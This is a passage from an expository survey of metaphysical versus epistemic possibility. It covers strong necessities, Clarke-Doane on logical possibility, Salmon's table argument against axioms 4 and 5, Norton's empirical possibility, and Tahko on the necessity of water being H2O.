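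Goff and Papineau, in *What's Wrong with Strong Necessities?*, dispute Chalmers's treatment of the examples. They call a term *radically opaque* if understanding it reveals nothing substantial about what it stands for. If "Cicero" and "Tully" are both radically opaque, "Cicero is Tully" is a strong necessity. Chalmers can always suggest that a name has some further content, such as "the man at the start of this chain of use", but Goff and Papineau think it is unclear what would justify this. They add that our concepts of experience might give rise to strong necessities even if no other concepts do.

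Goff and Papineau then write separately, because they disagree about the rest. Goff accepts that possibility depends on conceivability, but only when our conception is *transparent*, which roughly means that we know what we are conceiving of. We can conceive that water is not H₂O only because the concept of water does not reveal what water is. This gives Goff both scenarios and a narrower set of possible worlds, without treating possibility as basic. He still rejects physicalism, and thinks the best case against it is that we have transparent conceptions of both pain and C-fibre firing and can still conceive of one without the other.

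The physicalist David Papineau argues that metaphysical possibility has nothing to do with conceivability. He uses his own origins as an example. He was born in Como, and his father is Owen Papineau. If Kripke is right about parents, David Papineau could have been born elsewhere but could not have had a different father. Before we know the facts, a different father is as conceivable as a different birthplace. Once we assume the facts, both are inconceivable, since "His father is Owen and his father is not Owen" and "His birthplace is Como and his birthplace is not Como" are contradictions. A different father and a different birthplace are therefore equally conceivable in each case, although only the birthplace could have been different.

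Someone may reply that we can conceive of him with a birthplace other than his actual one, but not with a father other than his *actual* father. Papineau agrees, but notes that "actual", used in this way, is already a modal word, so the reply relies on the facts about possibility that conceivability was supposed to explain. Papineau suggests that metaphysical possibility concerns how history could causally have gone differently. If so, we have no reason to expect a possible world for everything we can coherently conceive.

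The example is a strong objection to Chalmers's claim that both kinds of possibility depend on what it is coherent to suppose. It removes a general reason for accepting step 2. Physicalists still have more to do, however, because the example does not show that zombies are impossible, and Papineau admits that he has only sketched the causal account.

In *Two Notions of Metaphysical Modality*, Mallozzi (2018) reaches a related conclusion without defending physicalism. She argues that for Kripke, possibility depends on the natures of things, while for Chalmers it depends on ideal reasoning. Someone who shares Kripke's view could therefore accept the two-dimensional account of meaning and still deny that many of the worlds Chalmers counts as possible really are.

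### The two arguments together

Yablo has used the question of God's existence against Chalmers. It seems conceivable that there is a necessarily existing God, and also conceivable that there isn't. If whatever is conceivable is possible, both are possible, which is a contradiction in S5, as the symmetry problem showed. The two-dimensional distinction doesn't seem to help, because no word here works like "water". Physicalists have a parallel argument that if physicalism is conceivable, then it is conceivable that *P* necessitates *Q*, and Chalmers's principle together with S5 implies that *P* does necessitate *Q*.

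Chalmers answers that a necessary God is not ideally conceivable. To conceive of one, we would have to conceive that God exists in every possible world even though a world without God is conceivable, which means conceiving that his principle is false. He holds that the principle is a priori, so ideal reasoning would rule this out. He says the same about physicalism. This reply is consistent, but it will convince only those who already accept the principle. He also mentions a more cautious reply, restricting the principle to claims that contain no modal words. The restricted principle would not cover "God exists necessarily" or "*P* necessitates *Q*", but it would still apply to zombies, since "*P* and not *Q*" contains no modal words.

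Yablo's complaint in *Concepts and consciousness* (1999) is closer to the objection from equivocation. Yablo says that Chalmers's case depends on a possible-worlds theory of understanding. Someone can fully understand "If matters are physically like so, there is pain" and still imagine it to be false, and Chalmers uses zombie worlds to explain how. Yablo thinks that this person does understand the sentence in the ordinary sense of "understand", but we don't need zombie worlds to explain what she can imagine. In a stricter sense we would need them, but then she does not understand "There is pain".

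If Yablo is right, using possible worlds to represent what reasoning leaves open makes step 2 look better supported than it is, because the representation then seems to include a metaphysically possible zombie world. If we instead use separate points for scenarios and for possible worlds, as the formalism allows, we can represent everything that is conceivable about zombies and leave open whether any zombie scenario is also a possible world. Step 2 is then clearly an additional metaphysical claim. Chalmers defends it as one, and says that even believers in strong necessities can accept scenarios.

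## Whether metaphysical possibility is a distinct and widest kind

All three objections assume that what might be and what might have been are different kinds of possibility. Philosophers who accept this usually also hold that metaphysical possibility is the widest objective kind. This means that anything possible in a sense that concerns the world itself, rather than what people know or ought to do, is metaphysically possible. Kripke describes metaphysical necessity as necessity "in the highest degree", and Timothy Williamson calls metaphysical modality the "maximal objective modality". On this orthodox view, a point where Kripke's lectern is made of ice can represent only somebody's ignorance. Jackson, who thinks a single space of worlds is enough, agrees that no objective kind of possibility is wider than metaphysical possibility.

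In *Metaphysical and Absolute Possibility*, Clarke-Doane explains why it matters whether metaphysical possibility is the widest objective kind. If it is, all the others are restrictions of it. For example, something is physically necessary if it is metaphysically necessary given the laws of physics. A philosopher who asks whether something could have been so, without qualification, can then expect a final answer. If there are wider kinds, calling something metaphysically impossible means only that one set of restrictions excludes it, as calling it physically impossible does.

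### Clarke-Doane's search for a test

Clarke-Doane thinks the orthodox view is an article of faith. The main rival he offers to metaphysical possibility is logical possibility, which covers whatever logic alone allows to have been the case. In this sense you could have had different parents, Hesperus could have been distinct from Phosphorus, and there could have been only finitely many prime numbers. Defenders of the orthodox view need a test of objectivity that this wider notion fails. Clarke-Doane considers several tests and finds that logical possibility, or a close variant, passes them all.

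| Proposed test for an objective kind of possibility | Clarke-Doane's answer |
|---|---|
| It does not concern knowledge, belief or obligation. | The definition of logical possibility mentions none of these. |
| Whatever is necessary is true (axiom T). | His chosen logic includes all the axioms of S5. |
| True identities are necessary, whatever names we use. | We can add this rule to the logic, and different parents remain possible. |
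| It is possibility without qualification. | Nobody has shown, without assuming the conclusion, that only logical possibility is qualified. |
| It concerns how the world could have been different. | Logical possibility does too. |

The last test comes closest to what Kripke had in mind. Kripke says that we stipulate possible worlds rather than discover them, so we can specify that a situation involves Nixon. Clarke-Doane replies that we can just as well specify that it involves Nixon with different parents. The obvious objection is that no such situation could have arisen. If this "could" is metaphysical, the objection assumes the disputed point that metaphysical possibility is the standard.

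Clarke-Doane also doubts Kripke's case for the necessity of identity. He says that "Hesperus" may pick out Hesperus at every world, and "Phosphorus" may pick out Phosphorus, without the two being one thing at every world. This seems less convincing, because both names actually refer to Venus and keep that reference at every world. Anyone who denies that the identity is necessary has to hold that a single planet could have been two.

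### Replies to Clarke-Doane

Some philosophers reply that logical possibility is merely epistemic. Mallozzi's *What Is Absolute Modality?* cites Dorothy Edgington's suggestion that, broadly, what is logically necessary is what an ideal reasoner could know a priori. Logical possibility would then be the same as deep epistemic possibility.

This works for the lectern and for Hesperus, because reasoning alone leaves both questions open, but it does not work for the primes. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, so reasoning rules out there being finitely many. That there are finitely many primes is therefore not deeply possible, and it is not strictly possible for anyone who knows the proof. Yet it is logically possible in Clarke-Doane's sense, because logic does not guarantee that any numbers exist. So at least one notion of possibility wider than metaphysical possibility is not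 epistemic in either sense.

Those who think metaphysical possibility is the widest kind could say that logical possibility is not real possibility, just a fact about what does not follow from the laws of logic. Clarke-Doane answers that metaphysical possibility could likewise be treated as just a fact about what does not conflict with certain principles of metaphysics. He does not claim that logical possibility is the widest kind either, since there may be an endless series of wider kinds.

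In her own reply, Mallozzi rejects the orthodox claim that metaphysical possibility is unrestricted, but keeps the claim that it is real, meaning that it concerns how things could really have been. Logic alone does not rule out that Saul Kripke was Rudolf Carnap's son, so we must add a principle about people's origins to rule it out. But she thinks such principles hold because of the natures of things, and that this makes metaphysical possibility special even though other kinds are wider.

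Clarke-Doane anticipates this reply. We could define a notion just like a person's nature except that it leaves out her parents, and he asks why possibility should depend on natures rather than on this. Mallozzi can answer that natures explain things, as the composition of a chemical substance explains why all its samples behave alike. This is a reason to care about natures, but it does not show that a thing must have the features that explain so much about it. For example, a woman's upbringing also explains a great deal about her, but she could have had a different one.

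In *Modal Objectivity* (2019), Clarke-Doane suggests that perhaps no claim of traditional interest to metaphysicians is necessary in every objective sense. If so, whether Queen Elizabeth II could have had other parents would have one answer for metaphysical possibility and another for logical possibility, and neither answer would be uniquely correct. Both kinds of possibility would still differ from epistemic possibility, because neither depends on what anyone knows.

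### Salmon's table

Salmon (1989), in *The Logic of What Might Have Been*, challenges the orthodox view in a different way. He accepts Kripke's claims about origins and argues from them that something can be possibly possible without being possible. His example is a wooden table called Woody. Many philosophers think a carpenter could have made Woody from slightly different wood, but not from entirely different wood.

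Suppose, for illustration, that Woody consists of 100 equal pieces, and that a carpenter could have made this very table with up to 30 different pieces, but no more. Now consider a series of worlds in which the carpenter replaces more and more of the original pieces.

| World | Original pieces replaced | Difference from *w*₀ | Difference from the previous world |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₀ (actual) | None | 0 | – |
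| *w*₁ | 1–30 | 30 | 30 |
| *w*₂ | 1–60 | 60 | 30 |
| *w*₃ | 1–90 | 90 | 30 |
| *w*₄ | 1–100 | 100 | 10 |

1. Woody could have come from the wood used at *w*₁, which differs from its actual wood by 30 pieces.
2. If it had, it could have come from the wood used at *w*₂, which differs by only 30 more.
3. So it is possibly possible that Woody came from the wood used at *w*₂.
4. But this is not possible, because that wood differs from Woody's actual wood by 60 pieces.

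This is a counterexample to axiom 4, the principle that whatever is possibly possible is possible. If we applied the axiom at each step of the series, it would follow that Woody could have come from the wood used at *w*₄, which includes none of the original pieces.

Axiom 5 (whatever is possible is necessarily possible) also fails. Let *v* be a world where the carpenter replaces only pieces 71–100. Both *v* and *w*₁ differ from the actual world by an amount within the limit, but they differ from each other by 60 pieces, which is over the limit. So Woody could have been made from the wood used at *w*₁, but this would not have been possible if *v* had come about.

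The limit need not be sharp. If the limit is vague, Salmon chooses wood that is only just definitely impossible for Woody. It is then not true that this wood is *necessarily* impossible for Woody, so the inference from "necessary" to "necessarily necessary" still fails.

At *w*₂, Woody comes from wood that it could not have come from, so *w*₂ is an impossible world. We still need *w*₂ to make it true that something is possibly possible. This doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance, so impossible worlds have a use outside the theory of knowledge. Salmon also accepts far stranger impossible worlds, including one where he is a credit card account. He treats metaphysical possibility as a restricted kind of logical possibility, just as physical possibility is usually thought to be a restricted kind of metaphysical possibility.

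### The defence of S5

David Lewis objected that inaccessible worlds are still worlds, and asked by what right we ignore them. On his view, metaphysical possibility is truth at some world, with no restriction. If Woody comes from the other wood at some world, then it could have come from that wood, and Salmon has abandoned the claim that origins are essential. Lewis's view also gives a quick proof of axiom 5. If *p* is possible, it is true at some world, so it is possible from every world and therefore necessarily possible.

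Salmon replies that this confuses two meanings of "world". A world can be any complete way for things to be, or it can be a complete way things *might have been*. Metaphysical possibility is truth at some world of the narrower sort, and which worlds are of that sort may be contingent. The proof assumes that a world that is in fact possible would still have been possible whatever had happened, and the case of *v* and *w*₁ casts doubt on that assumption. Salmon calls the refusal to consider impossible worlds the "ostrich approach".

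Salmon also answers Lewis's complaint that nobody explains what an inaccessible world is. One world is accessible from another when everything true at the first is possible according to the second. This definition takes possibility for granted, but so does Kripke, who denied that worlds give a reductive analysis of it. Salmon reports that Kripke was sympathetic to much of this and nearly convinced by the case of Woody.

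The appeal to unrestricted possibility is a weak defence of S5 because it assumes the orthodox view. Defenders do better to dispute the example. They can say that the carpenter could not have changed a single piece without making a different table, or that there is no limit to the changes. Either claim blocks the argument, but the first implies that Woody could not have had even one different splinter, and the second implies that Kripke was wrong about the lectern. They can also deny that the limit would have been different if the carpenter had used different wood, but it is hard to see why the wood used at *w*₀ should set the limit even at worlds where nobody made Woody from it.

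Adam Murray and Jessica Wilson propose a compromise in which what is possible depends on which world we treat as actual. If we treat *w*₀ as actual, it is necessary that Woody could not have come from the wood used at *w*₂, but if we treat *w*₁ as actual, Woody could have come from that wood. This keeps S5 for each choice of actual world. But Salmon's second step is about what would have been possible if the carpenter had used other wood, and it seems true even when we don't change which world we treat as actual.

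Plantinga's argument for God needs only symmetry to reach the conclusion that a maximally great being exists, and Salmon's example does not challenge symmetry. Salmon does doubt that symmetry is a truth of logic, but he offers no counterexample to it.

### Whether all possibility is epistemic

Other writers see no need for a second kind of possibility. O'Neill (2014), in *An Exposition of Possibility and Probability*, uses "a single notion of possibility as a personal epistemic concept", on which something is possible for a person if she does not know it to be false. He wants to compare possibility with probability, which he takes to measure a person's confidence, so he needs both to depend on the same person's knowledge. He rejects Hacking's suggestion that information people could easily obtain also counts, so on his definition the mate of the salvage ship spoke truly.

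The definition may suit his purpose, but it fails as an account of all talk about possibility. After looking in the box, Ana can say "I know the coin landed heads, but it could have landed tails." If "it could have landed tails" means that, for all she knows, the coin landed tails, then the second half of her sentence contradicts the first. But her sentence is consistent and, for an ordinary coin, true.

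"Could have" does not refer to what she knew earlier, even though tails was still open for her before she looked. Suppose she then discovers that the coin has two heads. Tails was open for her before she looked, yet she should now say that the coin could *not* have landed tails. Conversely, Descartes never doubted his own existence, but it was still contingent.

The philosopher of science John Norton makes a more careful proposal in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists* (2022). He accepts only logical possibility and what he calls *empirical* possibility, which is whatever our evidence positively supports to some degree. He distinguishes this from epistemic possibility because whether evidence supports a claim does not depend on what anyone believes, and because ignorance alone supports nothing. Nothing we know rules out wizards who levitate in some other universe, but we have no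 evidence for them either, so Norton does not count them as empirically possible.

Norton's test case is the thought that the Earth could have had two moons. Our evidence includes the fact that it has one, so two moons are impossible relative to that evidence. He says we can make sense of the thought either by removing that fact and associated facts from the evidence, or by considering a similar planet whose moons we know nothing about.

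The first method gives the right results for the coin. If we set aside how it landed and what Ana saw, the remaining evidence about the coin and the toss supports tails to degree 1/2. If the coin has two heads, and we keep that fact, the evidence gives tails no support. But we have to know which facts to set aside and which to keep. We set aside the result and its effects, and keep the make-up of the coin, because we are asking how this toss could have gone, so the method seems to rely on the notion it was meant to replace.

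*Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) raises another difficulty. Most physical theories allow a completely empty world, since it breaks none of their laws. But no evidence could positively support the claim that the world is empty, so on Norton's account an empty world is not possible, even hypothetically.

Norton's account also conflicts with possible-worlds semantics. He counts a claim as necessary when its support passes some high threshold, for instance a probability of 0.999. The chance of no heads in ten tosses of a fair coin is 1/1024, so "there is at least one head" counts as necessary. If any support is enough for possibility, it is also possible that there are none. "Necessarily *p*" and "possibly not *p*" are then both true, which the standard clauses do not allow. Norton concludes that the standard clauses are at fault. But the coin could come up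 tails ten times, and the "necessary" claim would then be false. It seems better to call such claims very probable.

### Convention and the nature of water

Ana's remark about the coin shows that some possibility is not epistemic, but it doesn't show that this possibility is metaphysical in Kripke's sense. Physical possibility is enough to account for her example, since the toss could have gone differently under the same laws of nature. The case for a separate metaphysical kind depends on claims such as "Water is necessarily H₂O", and Norton thinks these merely combine the results of chemistry with our habits of speech. He says that if we had also decided to call iron pyrites "gold", the possibilities in chemistry would have been the same.

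Kripke could agree with that remark. If we had used "gold" differently, the sentence "Gold is an element" would have expressed a different claim, but it does not follow that the claim we actually express could have been false. Showing that convention is the source of the necessity requires an account like Alan Sidelle's, which Tahko describes and rejects in *Soames's Deflationism About Modality*. Sidelle divides "Water is necessarily H₂O" into two parts. One is a rule of language that nothing counts as water unless it shares the deep explanatory features of the stuff we call "water". The other is the discovery that the relevant feature is being H₂O. On his view, the discovery concerns only what is actually so, and all the necessity comes from the rule.

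Tahko argues that Soames, who firmly opposes such views, ends up with nearly the same account. Soames derives the necessity from a stipulation that "water" stands for whatever underlying characteristic explains the main features of our samples. Tahko thinks that anyone who wants the necessity to be about water itself needs a principle about substances, and he compares two:

- Substances are the same if and only if they have the same molecular composition.
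- Only a substance's actual molecular composition could produce its chemical properties.

Philosophers usually support the first principle with their intuition that XYZ would not be water. Tahko objects that many philosophers of chemistry do not share this intuition, and that an intuition about what to call "water" may reveal only a convention. The second principle would provide better support, because if nothing but H₂O could behave as water does, that would be true however we used the word.

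Tahko does not establish the second principle, and it is hard to see how anyone could know it a priori, as he requires. Soames thinks that reasoning alone cannot settle whether another molecule could do everything water does. If the principle is true, it also creates a problem for two-dimensional semantics, which treats the XYZ world as a possible world that verifies "Water is not H₂O". The principle rules out such a world because it implies that no liquid other than H₂O could have all the chemical properties of water.
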